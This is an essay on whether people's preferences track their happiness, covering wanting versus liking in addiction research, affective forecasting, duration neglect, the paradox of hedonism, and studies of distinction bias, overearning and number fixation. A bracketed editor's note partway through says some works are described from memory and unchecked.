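The animals in these experiments already liked sugar, but Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether rats could come to want a cue that had only ever led to something nasty. Each time the researchers slid a metal lever into the cage, the rats got a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to find the lever repulsive. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not yet tasted the salt while short of sodium, so they couldn't have been acting on a memory of enjoying it.

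As Berridge and Robinson noted in 1998, an appetite for salt makes salty food more pleasant as well as more attractive, so the rats would probably have enjoyed the salt if they had got it. That means the experiment isn't quite a case of wanting without liking. It shows that wanting doesn't have to come from remembered pleasure, but not that the rats wanted something bad for them.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment that comes closer to that, in which rats encountered a rod that gave them mild but painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice. When researchers paired these encounters with stimulation of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, the rats kept touching the rod and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. The stimulation didn't make the shocks less unpleasant. Unlike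 the man with amnesia, who used his faulty toaster because he had forgotten the last shock, the rats went back after shocks they had just felt.

### How a cue acquires its pull

Berridge and Robinson call this kind of attraction "incentive salience". The brain can attach it to a reward or to a cue that predicts one, and the cue then grabs the animal's attention and draws the animal towards it. Some rats that have learned that a lever signals food approach the lever instead of the place where the food arrives. Drug users sometimes pick up pebbles that look like lumps of the drug, and they call this "chasing ghosts".

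How much people want something varies with their situation. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. Uncertainty about a reward can also strengthen wanting. Rats are more attracted to a cue that precedes food half the time than to one that always does, which may help explain the appeal of gambling.

Berridge and Aldridge classified incentive salience as a form of decision utility. They argued that cues can suddenly raise this decision utility through the brain's dopamine system. Someone can therefore predict exactly how much she will enjoy a cigarette and still want it more than that enjoyment warrants. If an economist asked what she would pay for it, her answer would depend on whether she had just seen somebody smoking.

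### From stronger wanting to addiction

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. But many people relapse months after their withdrawal symptoms end, and cocaine is addictive even though it causes only weak withdrawal. In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed a different explanation, the incentive-sensitization theory.

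Some effects of a drug become stronger with repeated use, especially when people take it in bouts with breaks between them. In susceptible people, the dopamine system reacts more and more strongly to the drug and to the cues around it. This sensitisation can last for years after they stop taking the drug. Since dopamine drives wanting but not liking, they want the drug more while their pleasure from it stays the same or declines. Months later, a familiar street or a vivid memory can set off an intense urge in someone who no longer feels any withdrawal and doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much.

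The theory doesn't require addicts to stop enjoying their drugs. Robinson and Berridge cited a ten-year study of heavy drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high. An economist who measured a drink's value to them by their desire for it would have concluded that the drink benefited them more as the years passed.

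In extreme cases, people may not notice what they want. The researcher Fischman let cocaine users choose between a button that delivered a very small dose and one that delivered salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide further evidence that people can want what they do not enjoy. The disease destroys dopamine neurons, and untreated patients are less likely than other people to develop addictions. Up to 45 percent of patients who take drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, such as an urge to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients also crave another dopamine medicine, L-dopa, and take far more than their doctors prescribe, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

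Robinson and Berridge don't think sensitisation explains all drug use. Only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and many others take drugs for pleasure, company or relief from distress. They also allow that weakened self-control contributes to addiction. They are more sceptical of theories that treat addiction mainly as a habit, since people with addictions often have to find new suppliers and new ways of getting money.

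After thirty years, Robinson and Berridge judged that the evidence had strengthened their theory, and that neuroscientists now agree that dopamine's main role in reward is to produce wanting. They were reviewing their own work, and parts of it are still disputed. Some brain scans of addicted people show a weaker dopamine response to drugs, not a stronger one. Robinson and Berridge replied that a scanner contains none of the cues that trigger the sensitised response, and that researchers did find a stronger response when they let cocaine users prepare the drug with their usual equipment. Other scientists doubt that opioid addiction depends on dopamine at all. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) argued that the theory covers opioid addiction, but acknowledged that this was controversial.

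### Do the results apply to ordinary human pleasures?

A rat's facial expressions are indirect evidence of how it feels, and Berridge and Robinson think that liking, as they measure it, need not be conscious. If happiness is defined as pleasant feeling, it therefore matters whether people report the same split between wanting and liking, and to some extent they do. Parkinson's patients who lack dopamine still rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, blocking dopamine receptors or reducing dopamine through diet lowered people's ratings of how much they wanted more of a food or drug, but not their ratings of how pleasant it was.

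A more serious objection in the same review is that people normally want things because of their reward value, and the exceptions often involve addiction or artificial interference with the dopamine system. Poisoning neurons can prove that two systems are separable without showing how often they separate in a healthy brain. There is less evidence about everyday temptations. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* describes studies in which people prone to binge eating showed a stronger implicit pull towards sweet, fatty foods. These studies compared different people at one time, so they can't establish whether the pull caused the overeating or resulted from it. The experiments make it plausible that something like incentive salience keeps the television watcher in her chair, but none of them tested this.

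Dopamine may also make animals more willing to work for rewards. *Putting desire on a budget* cites experiments by Salamone and colleagues in which changing dopamine levels didn't alter which food animals preferred when the food was freely available, but more dopamine made them work harder for the better food when they had to work for it. This would be a problem for Marshall's calculation, because the animals work harder without any change in which food they prefer or, judging by the mutant mice, in how much they enjoy it.

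### What learning can explain

Many researchers think dopamine's job is to help animals learn what to expect. In a simple model of learning, an animal keeps an estimate of how good something will be and corrects it after each experience:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (reward − old estimate)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the animal learns, and the term in brackets is the animal's surprise. Suppose an animal finds a bush whose berries are always worth 8 units of reward. It expects no reward at first, and a is one half.

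| Visit | Expected reward | Actual reward | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The animal's expectation, which draws it back to the bush, rises towards 8, while its surprise, which it learns from, falls towards zero. If wanting followed the expectation and pleasure followed the surprise, the animal would soon be strongly drawn to a bush that hardly pleased it. Better berries would please it only until it got used to them. If the berries became worth 12 after the fourth visit, when it expects 7.5, its surprise would jump to 4.5 and then shrink again.

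Dopamine neurons behave somewhat like the surprise in this model. After training, they can stop responding to an expected reward and respond to the cue instead. But the rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still enjoyed sugar, so this signal can't be the pleasure of a sweet taste. The model may better describe excitement, or satisfaction at doing better than expected. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, a forum post, used ideas about learning to explain why a beginner keeps playing golf when most holes frustrate him. An occasional good shot is enough to keep him motivated. The post warned that formal research treats wanting and liking as separate systems, not as two aspects of learning.

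The simple model has trouble explaining the salt experiment. If each mouthful of salt is worth −10, three mouthfuls lower the lever's estimated value from 0 to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. Losing sodium doesn't change these experiences, so the estimate should stay at −8.75 and the rats should keep avoiding the lever until they taste the salt again. Instead, they jumped on it. A more sophisticated learner could have remembered that the lever meant salt and judged salt by its present needs. That model would fit the result, but only by letting the body's state change the lever's value at once, as Berridge and Robinson think it does.

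Mice can also learn without dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes an experiment on mice genetically unable to make dopamine. After caffeine made them active, they learned where to find food in a maze. They showed this later, when the researchers restored their dopamine. Without dopamine, the mice could like food and learn about it, but they didn't seek it.

### Why natural selection would leave a gap

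Ng traces people's irrationality partly to biology, since natural selection favours reproduction and not happiness.

Suppose two animals want ripe fruit equally strongly, but one enjoys it much more. If they eat the same amount and are otherwise alike, they will have the same number of offspring on average. Selection will keep the strength of the wanting roughly in line with the fruit's benefit to reproduction, but it does not directly keep enjoyment in line with wanting.

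Pleasure probably helps animals learn what to seek. An animal that enjoys a new food can learn to look for it again, while one that enjoyed eating poison would soon come to harm. This would explain why people usually like what they want. But learning doesn't require pleasure to last. In the berry example, the animal only needs to know whether the berries are better or worse than it expected. Once its estimate is right, it can keep returning to them without feeling any surprise.

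Wanting is probably most misleading where people's surroundings differ from those in which it evolved. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes the view that drugs "induce a false signal of a fitness benefit". They act on the brain system that drew our ancestors towards food and mates, but they provide neither.

Selection can explain why wanting and liking can differ, but not how much they differ for any particular good. An economist would need to know the size of that difference to correct Marshall's calculation.

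## Do people know how to make themselves happy?

A smoker who has just seen someone light up may want a cigarette more than she expects to enjoy it. But people can also go wrong when they want things exactly as much as they expect to enjoy them, because they may misjudge how an event will feel or misremember how the last one felt. They may even make themselves less happy by trying too hard to be happy.

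### Forecasting feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. *Affective forecasting* (Happier Lives Institute, 2022) concludes from earlier studies that people are generally good at predicting whether a change in their lives will feel good or bad. They are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be, and usually overestimate it. This is part of the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate both how strong feelings will be and how long they will last.

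In *Immune neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to forecast how happy they would be in general after various events. They compared these forecasts with the happiness of people who had been through the events. Everyone rated happiness on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

| Event | Time after the event | Forecast happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
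| Starting a relationship | 6 months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Breaking up | 2 months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
| Getting tenure | First 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failing to get tenure | First 5 years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| One's candidate wins an election | 1 month | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| One's candidate loses an election | 1 month | 4.07 | 5.33 |

The forecasts for a new relationship and an election victory were close enough that chance could explain the differences, but those for all three bad events were much too gloomy.

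The first two studies compared one group's forecasts with another group's reported happiness. Students who had been through a breakup may have ended the relationship themselves, or cared less about relationships to begin with. The tenure study had only seven people who had recently failed to get tenure. The election study is more convincing because the same Texas voters made the forecasts and later reported how they felt, although the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57. Supporters of Ann Richards rated their happiness at 5.00 on election day and expected it to fall to 4.07 if George W. Bush won. Bush won, and a month later they rated it at 5.33.

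Gilbert and colleagues suspected that people overlook how good they are at consoling themselves. A woman whose partner leaves her may soon decide that he was never right for her. This works best when she doesn't notice herself doing it, so she is unlikely to allow for it when she forecasts her feelings. The researchers called this oversight immune neglect, by analogy with the body's defences against disease. It would explain why forecasts were less accurate for bad events, since people have no need to console themselves after good ones. The Richards supporters' responses also fit this explanation. They had expected their opinion of Bush to stay the same if he won, but they rated him more highly a month later, before he had taken office. However, losing a partner or a job may just be a bigger event than gaining one, which would be a simpler explanation for the difference between good and bad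 events.

Another cause of the impact bias is focalism. When people imagine an event, they think about little else, but when it happens they also have deadlines and meals to think about. Suppose a new car makes its owner 3 points happier whenever she thinks about it, and she thinks about it for one of her 16 waking hours. Her average happiness rises by 3/16, or about 0.19 points. If she forecasts this effect by imagining herself admiring the car, she will overestimate it sixteenfold.

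These errors would cancel out of Marshall's calculation if people exaggerated all effects equally, but the relationship study suggests that they don't. Single students expected a new relationship to raise their happiness by 0.62 points, which was about right. Students who had never been through a breakup expected one to lower their happiness by 1.38 points, but students who had recently been through one were no less happy than those who never had. If the students' willingness to pay followed their forecasts, they would pay far too much to avoid a breakup relative to what they would pay to find a partner.

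### Feelings about an event and feelings in general

In most of this research, people imagine an event and then forecast how happy they will be "in general". Later, the researcher asks how happy they are in general without mentioning the event. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that people misunderstand the first question because they have just imagined the event, and think the researcher wants to know how they will feel about it.

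Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students before the 2008 American presidential election. They asked half the students how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and the other half how happy they would be about his winning. The two groups gave almost the same answers. On a nine-point scale, Obama supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the victory, while John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

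After Obama won, students who rated their happiness in general gave less extreme answers than they had predicted. But when the researchers asked about the victory itself, McCain supporters felt about as they had expected, and Obama supporters felt slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.89 for the question about the victory and 0.30 for the general question. The 0.89 correlation combines both candidates' supporters, and it takes little self-knowledge to foresee that Obama's supporters would be happier than McCain's that Obama won. The average forecasts within each group are therefore better evidence that people knew how they would feel.

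In a second study, between 75 and 81 percent of students, depending on the wording of the answers, said they had taken the general question to be about the election result. A third study tried to prevent this misunderstanding. Before some students forecast their general happiness after an exam, the researchers asked how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students who then got a lower grade than they expected, these questions reduced the average error by about two thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63. These students still expected to be less happy than they were.

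Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies. When researchers asked about general happiness some time after an event, people had overestimated their feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. The average was 0.37 when the delayed question mentioned the event, and about zero when researchers asked about feelings toward the event immediately after it.

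Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out studies that contradicted its claims, misclassified others, and combined conditions meant to have opposite effects. According to their recalculation, people still overestimated their feelings by about half a standard deviation when the question mentioned the event, with or without a delay. Levine, Lench and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively, and that only seven studies had asked about the event after a delay. Even on the recalculated figures, the error was largest for delayed questions about general happiness.

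The reply also included a new experiment in which people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the article and gave an average rating of 4.33 when asked immediately, a difference that could have been chance. The average was only 3.41 among people who first answered questions about things like how well written the article was, and 2.93 among those who first watched a neutral video for two minutes. This supports Levine's view that people can predict a feeling while their attention is on its cause. It also shows how quickly the feeling can fade once they think about something else.

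Both sides accepted that people overestimate how much events will affect their general happiness, and this is the more important error for measuring welfare. Total experienced utility includes all the moments when a person isn't thinking about her new car or her lost election. Knowing how she will feel when she thinks about them is useful only if she also knows how often she will do so. When something holds her attention while it lasts, such as a concert or a visit to the dentist, her feelings about it are a large part of its effect on her, so her forecasts, and the preferences based on them, are probably more reliable for a concert than for a car.

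### Forecasts after major life events

Surveys that follow the same people for years avoid some of these difficulties. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, a 2017 working paper by the economists Odermatt and Stutzer (journal version 2019), used a German survey that asked people every year how satisfied they were with their lives. It also asked how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Neither question mentioned a particular event, so the misunderstanding that Levine described was less likely.

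The researchers studied people who had recently lost a spouse or a job, or become disabled. They compared each person's forecast in the first interview after the event with that person's satisfaction about five years later. The table gives the estimated effects in points on an eleven-point scale, relative to the person's satisfaction more than three years before the event.

| Event | Effect in the first year | Forecast effect in five years | Actual effect after five years |
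|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| Job loss when a workplace closed | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 |

Widowed people expected their satisfaction to recover only about halfway, but on average it returned to its earlier level. Unemployed people were also too pessimistic, but by less (0.21 points). The error for disability was about as large as for unemployment, but the evidence for it was weaker. People who married overestimated how satisfied they would be five years later. The researchers found no consistent error after separation or divorce.

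Pessimists might be more likely to lose their jobs, which would make unemployment look like the cause of their pessimism. So the researchers looked separately at people whose workplaces had closed, and found an even larger error. Widowed people seem to have been too pessimistic at least partly because they didn't foresee how far they would adapt to being alone. Not expecting to find a new partner doesn't seem to explain all of the error, since those who remained widowed made errors of a similar size.

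The survey has its own limits. It measured life satisfaction, not day-to-day feeling. Bereavement may also change what someone means by a rating of 7, and a recent widow may not want to tell an interviewer that she expects to be happier in five years. Even if her forecast was sincere, she made it after her husband died, so it doesn't show how accurately she would have predicted her life without him while he was still alive.

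Wrong forecasts matter to economists because people act on them. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, argued that people distort their preferences when they underestimate how far they will adapt and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are focusing on. The University of Basel, summarising the German findings in *Happiness research* (2019), noted that people tend to adapt easily to material goods but less easily to social circumstances. Someone who overlooks this might accept a longer commute to afford a bigger house, and lose evenings with friends that she would have kept enjoying.

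### Choosing by memory

People could correct bad forecasts by learning from experience, but only if they remember the experience accurately. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues asked people to go through two trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so for most of them. When the researchers later let them choose which trial to repeat, most chose the long one.

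Kahneman and his colleagues explained this by duration neglect, people's tendency to give little weight to how long an experience lasted when they look back on it. They judge the experience mainly by how it felt at its most intense and at its end. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 during the first minute of each trial and 6 during the extra half minute. Averaging the worst and final moments gives 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so the long trial seems better in memory. But the long trial contains more pain in total, because adding up the pain in each half minute gives 8 + 8 + 6 = 22, compared with 8 + 8 = 16 for the short trial.

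Sums like these assume that each step on the scale represents the same amount of pain. Wodak (2018) argued in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?* that we have no good reason to believe this. People asked to rate the loudness of sounds use a roughly logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it, and they may rate pain the same way. If each extra point meant twice as much pain, one minute at 8 would be far worse than three minutes at 3, although simple addition gives totals of 8 and 9. Wodak applied his argument to Kahneman's claim that judging experiences by their peak and end is a systematic bias.

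The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the basic puzzle about the cold water. The long trial contained everything in the short trial, followed by more pain. If adding pain to an experience can't improve it, the long trial was worse on any scale that counts the last 30 seconds as painful.

Another objection is that researchers may create some duration neglect by the way they ask. Levine and colleagues cite work by Ariely and Loewenstein, who argued that people asked to rate a past experience think the researcher wants to know how pleasant it was on average, which needn't depend on how long it lasted. When Ariely and Loewenstein changed the context to make people less likely to read the question this way, people paid more attention to duration. This could explain the odd ratings, but it is a less natural explanation of the choice in the cold-water experiment, because anyone who chooses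 to repeat a trial has to go through all of it.

A participant could defend choosing the long trial by saying that he would have the memory for longer than the pain, so a milder ending was worth another half minute in the water. This would be sensible if the milder ending spared him more unhappiness later than the extra pain caused, but the memory of a minute in cold water probably troubles people very little. He could also say that he prefers experiences that improve as they go on, and a preference theorist who accepts this would have to say that the long trial was better for him.

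It seems more likely that people chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant without thinking about its length. We could check by describing the options differently, telling participants at the end of the short trial that they can take their hand out now or leave it in for another 30 painful seconds. Few of them would be likely to leave it in.

[Note to the editor, to be deleted: the supplied pages don't cover the 1993 cold-water experiment or the works by Butler, Sidgwick, Railton, Mauss, Zerwas, and Folk and Dunn discussed below. I describe them from memory, so the brief's requirement to confirm authors, dates and figures is still unmet for them.]

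If so, their preference depended on how they had come to think about the trials, and it is poor evidence of which trial was better for them.

### Can people be happier by not aiming at happiness?

Even someone with accurate forecasts and a perfect memory has to decide how much to think about happiness while she pursues it. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler argued that people get pleasure from satisfying desires for particular things, such as food, friendship or success at a task. A person who cared only about her own happiness would have no such desires, and so would have little to enjoy. Henry Sidgwick later wrote that the desire for pleasure defeats its own aim when it is too dominant, which he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism.

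A violinist absorbed in a difficult piece, for example, may enjoy it a great deal. If she keeps stopping to ask whether she is enjoying herself, she will play worse and enjoy it less. Sidgwick didn't think this made the pursuit of happiness hopeless. The violinist can decide to play because she expects to enjoy it, and then forget about enjoyment while she plays.

The philosopher Peter Railton developed this reply in the 1980s. He distinguished between wanting the happiest possible life and choosing actions by calculating how much happiness each will bring. A sophisticated hedonist, as he called her, wants the happiest possible life but avoids such calculation when it would make her less happy. She can love her friends for their own sake and care about playing well for its own sake. She remains a hedonist because she would try to change these attachments if they stopped being part of a happy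 life.

Preference-based measures can therefore misstate happiness even when people make no mistake. Suppose the violinist would pay $100 for a lesson because she cares so much about playing well, but the lesson will bring her only as much happiness as spending $60 on other things. Her willingness to pay overstates the lesson's effect on her happiness by $40. If she cared less about music, she might spend her money more efficiently but lose much of the pleasure of playing. Buying the lesson is irrational under Ng's definition if it makes her less happy than the alternative, but on Railton's view it can come from a character she has good reason to keep.

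### Valuing happiness and worrying about it

In 2011, Iris Mauss and colleagues tested a related idea, that people who value happiness highly might set themselves a standard they can't meet and then feel disappointed, especially when things are going well and they have no excuse for being unhappy. In their first study, women who valued happiness more were less happy than other women when they had little stress in their lives, but not when they had a lot.

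That study couldn't show which came first, since unhappy people may come to value happiness more. So in a second study, the researchers led some women to value happiness more, then showed them a happy or a sad film. These women responded less positively to the happy film than a control group did, and disappointment with their own feelings accounted for the difference. They responded no differently to the sad film. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it tested only a brief reaction to a film, and only in women.

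Felicia Zerwas, Mauss and colleagues argued in 2024 that earlier research had combined two attitudes to happiness, aspiration and concern. People who aspire to happiness consider it a very important goal, while people who are concerned about it keep judging whether they are happy enough. The researchers found that concern went with lower well-being but that aspiration did not. People who were more concerned tended to feel bad about their own feelings during pleasant events. For example, someone might be disappointed that she isn't enjoying a birthday party more. These negative reactions seemed to explain the link between concern and lower well-being.

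The researchers did not experimentally change how concerned people were, so unhappiness could be a cause of the concern as well as a result. But the findings fit Sidgwick's advice. Wanting to be happy seems fairly harmless, though constantly checking one's progress may not be.

### Which methods work?

In a 2023 review, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn examined the five methods that news articles about happiness recommended most often: expressing gratitude, being more sociable, meditating, exercising and spending time in nature. They looked for experiments that met modern standards, with either enough participants to detect a realistic effect or an analysis plan registered in advance. Registration matters because researchers who can try many analyses and report only the best one often find effects that aren't there.

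Few studies met these standards, and Folk and Dunn concluded that some of the most popular advice lacks strong scientific support. Exercise and meditation may still make people happier, but many of the older experiments were too small to test this reliably, and many of the better ones measured mood only for a short time.

They reviewed a wider range of methods in 2024, this time including only experiments with analyses registered in advance. They found fairly good evidence that being more sociable makes people happier, and strong evidence that giving money to people in need does. The evidence for other common recommendations, such as random acts of kindness, was surprisingly weak.

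If researchers with control groups can't yet say whether many of these methods work, people choosing among them are unlikely to know. Someone who feels better after a month of meditation can't tell how she would have felt without it. The amount she would pay for another month reflects her belief that it helped, which may be wrong even if she has thought about it carefully.

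## Why do people pursue larger amounts that add little happiness?

People can tell whether their salary has gone up more easily than whether a month of meditation has made them happier. Someone choosing between an interesting job that pays $60,000 and a tedious one that pays $70,000 knows the exact difference in pay but can only guess how different her days will feel. Several experiments suggest that people in her position give too much weight to the salary figure.

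### Comparing options side by side

The example of the two jobs comes from *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004). When the woman chooses, she sees both salaries at once, and $70,000 is plainly more than $60,000. Once she has taken a job, she lives with one salary and has only a rough sense of whether it is good. She doesn't need a comparison to notice that her work is boring. Hsee and Zhang therefore predicted that people who compare options will exaggerate differences of degree, such as $10,000 in salary, but not differences in kind, such as interesting versus tedious work. They called this exaggeration the distinction bias.

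In their first experiment, 249 students imagined they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some read four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each. The others read only one figure and rated how they would feel. The scale ran from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy).

| Copies sold | Students who compared all four | Students who saw only one |
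|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected to be 5.20 points happier with 240 sales than with 80. Among students who each saw just one figure, the difference was 0.72 points, which could have been chance. Comparing the figures also led students to undervalue the first 80 sales. If these students had paid for publicity in line with their predictions, they would have paid about three times as much for the next 160 sales as for the first 80. Judging by the students who saw one figure, the first 80 were worth about seven times as much as the next 160.

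These feelings were all imagined, so in a second experiment some of the 360 students actually read a list of 10 or 25 words, either pleasant (such as "love") or unpleasant (such as "hatred"). Students who compared the tasks expected to be less happy after reading 25 unpleasant words than after 10 (3.33 against 4.00), but those who read one of the lists felt about the same after either (4.64 and 4.62). Other students were told about only one list and predicted their feelings without reading it, and their answers were close to those of the actual readers. This suggests that the error came from comparing the lists rather than from not having tried the task.

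Ratings from separate groups can be hard to compare. In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked some people to rate how large the number 9 was and others to rate 221, and 9 received the higher average rating. People presumably judged 9 against other small numbers and 221 against other three-digit numbers. A student who imagined selling 80 books may likewise have had a small print run in mind, so her rating of 7 may not mean the same thing as a 7 from someone who imagined selling 240.

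Hsee and Zhang's third experiment is harder to explain this way. They offered students at a Chinese university a choice between writing about a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65 percent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. The proportion was the same among students who chose for other people and were told to make them as happy as possible. Other students were given only one of the options and didn't know about the other. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. One group was happy and the other unhappy, which is a bigger difference than people using the scale differently would produce. The larger chocolate was no more enjoyable than the smaller one.

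To check whether the choosers knew this and wanted more chocolate anyway, the researchers asked 33 other students which option would make people happier. Sixty-six percent named the failure with the larger chocolate, so it seems that most choosers were trying to pick the happier option and got it wrong.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed, although the result for book sales replicated.

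The bias also disappears for some quantities. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with a professor's grade for the book, students who saw one grade gave nearly the same ratings as those who compared all four. Students know how good a B is without seeing an A next to it. Many adults know nearly as well what their own salary is worth to them, so the bias's effect on choices between jobs is uncertain. Hsee and Zhang did not test those choices.

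They advised judging an option the way one will later experience it. A man buying loudspeakers should listen to one pair, take a break, and then listen to the other. If he switches between them with a remote control, he may pay for a difference in sound that he will never notice at home. But a woman choosing a dress for a party should compare dresses, because the guests will compare hers with others.

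### Working for points

People can also predict their enjoyment correctly but fail to act on the prediction. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied what happens when people receive a "medium", such as points or money, whose only value is what they can exchange it for.

AcaWiki's summary of the paper *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which students could work for six minutes to get a gallon of vanilla ice cream or for seven minutes to get a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. Another group chose between the same tasks but earned points to exchange for the ice cream, 60 for the six-minute task and 100 for the seven-minute task. Vanilla required at least 50 points and pistachio required 100. More than half of this group chose the longer task.

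Each of the first six minutes earned 10 points, while the seventh earned 40. The extra minute therefore looked very rewarding, though it only got students a different flavour. The points had no other use. Hsee and Zhang reported that most participants said they preferred vanilla, even though they might have inferred that pistachio was better because it required more points.

Points can also make an uncertain reward seem certain, if the worker is sure to get the points but not what she hopes to exchange them for. And they can hide diminishing returns. Suppose each hour of work earns 100 points, and the first 100 points buy ten chocolates, the next 100 buy five more, and the next 100 buy two more. The third hour earns as many points as the first but only a fifth as many chocolates. Someone who focuses on the points may work all three hours, even if she would have stopped sooner had she focused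 on the chocolates.

### Earning more than one can use

A person who earns more than she spends may be saving for old age, worried about illness, or fond of her job, so it is hard to say that anyone in ordinary life earns too much. For *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and three colleagues designed an artificial experiment that removed most of these reasons. Hsee reasoned that if people still overearn without them, the tendency must be real, according to Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*.

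Participants sat alone at a computer with a headset. For five minutes, they could relax to music or press a key to hear a noise that earned them chocolate (paper quoted in Bownds, 2013). In the next five minutes, they could eat what they had earned. They knew they would forfeit any chocolate they didn't eat (*Mindless accumulation*, a forum thread). High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120 (Association for Psychological Science, *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*).

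High earners predicted that they would eat 3.75 chocolates on average, but HuffPost reports that they earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. Low earners earned fewer than they thought they could eat. Both groups listened to the noise for about the same length of time, despite a sixfold difference in pay. This fits the researchers' explanation that people work until they are tired, without considering whether they have enough, which they called mindless accumulation.

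High earners did underestimate their appetites, but only by about half a chocolate. They might sensibly have earned one or two spares in case they were hungrier than expected, but they earned more than six spares. An economist who applied Marshall's method to the tenth chocolate would conclude that it was worth at least 20 noises to the person who earned it, even though, on average, it was thrown away uneaten.

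Five minutes of noise is a small sacrifice, and some participants may have pressed the key because there was little else to do. Later experiments make boredom a less likely explanation. In one, described by Big Think, people earned jokes, and those who earned more were less happy. Participants accumulated less when the researchers first reminded them how much they thought they needed. In another experiment, half the participants learned when they reached 12 chocolates that they could earn no more. According to the paper's summary, stopping people from earning too much in this way could make them happier. Removing an option can't help someone who chooses well, because she would have used it only if it was good for her.

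### Numbers beside words

Merely expressing one feature of an option as a number can also change what people choose. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, which they called quantification fixation, in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants.

In one study, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel with a middling rating and an expensive hotel with an excellent one. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. In the first group, 51.6 percent chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33.0 percent in the second.

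People may not have known exactly what the symbols meant, so the researchers defined their terms in another experiment. The 2,000 participants decided which of two engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance, and the other was more likely to stay with the company. The researchers described these chances in numbers or in words, and told participants which number each phrase stood for. "Likely", for instance, meant 70 percent.

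| What participants saw as a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8% |

People chose between the engineers similarly whether both chances were numbers or neither was, but their choices shifted when only one was a number. A separate experiment about restaurants found no evidence that participants assumed people measure what they think is important. About as many participants called cost the more important consideration when they saw travel time in numbers as when they saw cost in numbers. Chang and colleagues think numbers get more weight because people find them easier to compare. The effect was weaker when the researchers used awkward numbers, such as 23/92 in place of 25/100, which supports this explanation.

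The hotel and promotion experiments don't show which choice was better for anyone. In another experiment, people hired a worker and earned a bonus that depended on the worker's answers to trivia questions. Workers' scores on a maths game predicted those answers better than their scores on a game about angles. People who saw the angles scores as numbers and the maths scores as bars earned 6 percent less than people who saw the reverse. Number fixation helped the second group because the scores they saw as numbers happened to be the more useful ones. It could distort a measure of welfare based on preferences, because people usually have numbers for pay, price and floor area, but only words for friendship or interesting work.

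### When a metric replaces an aim

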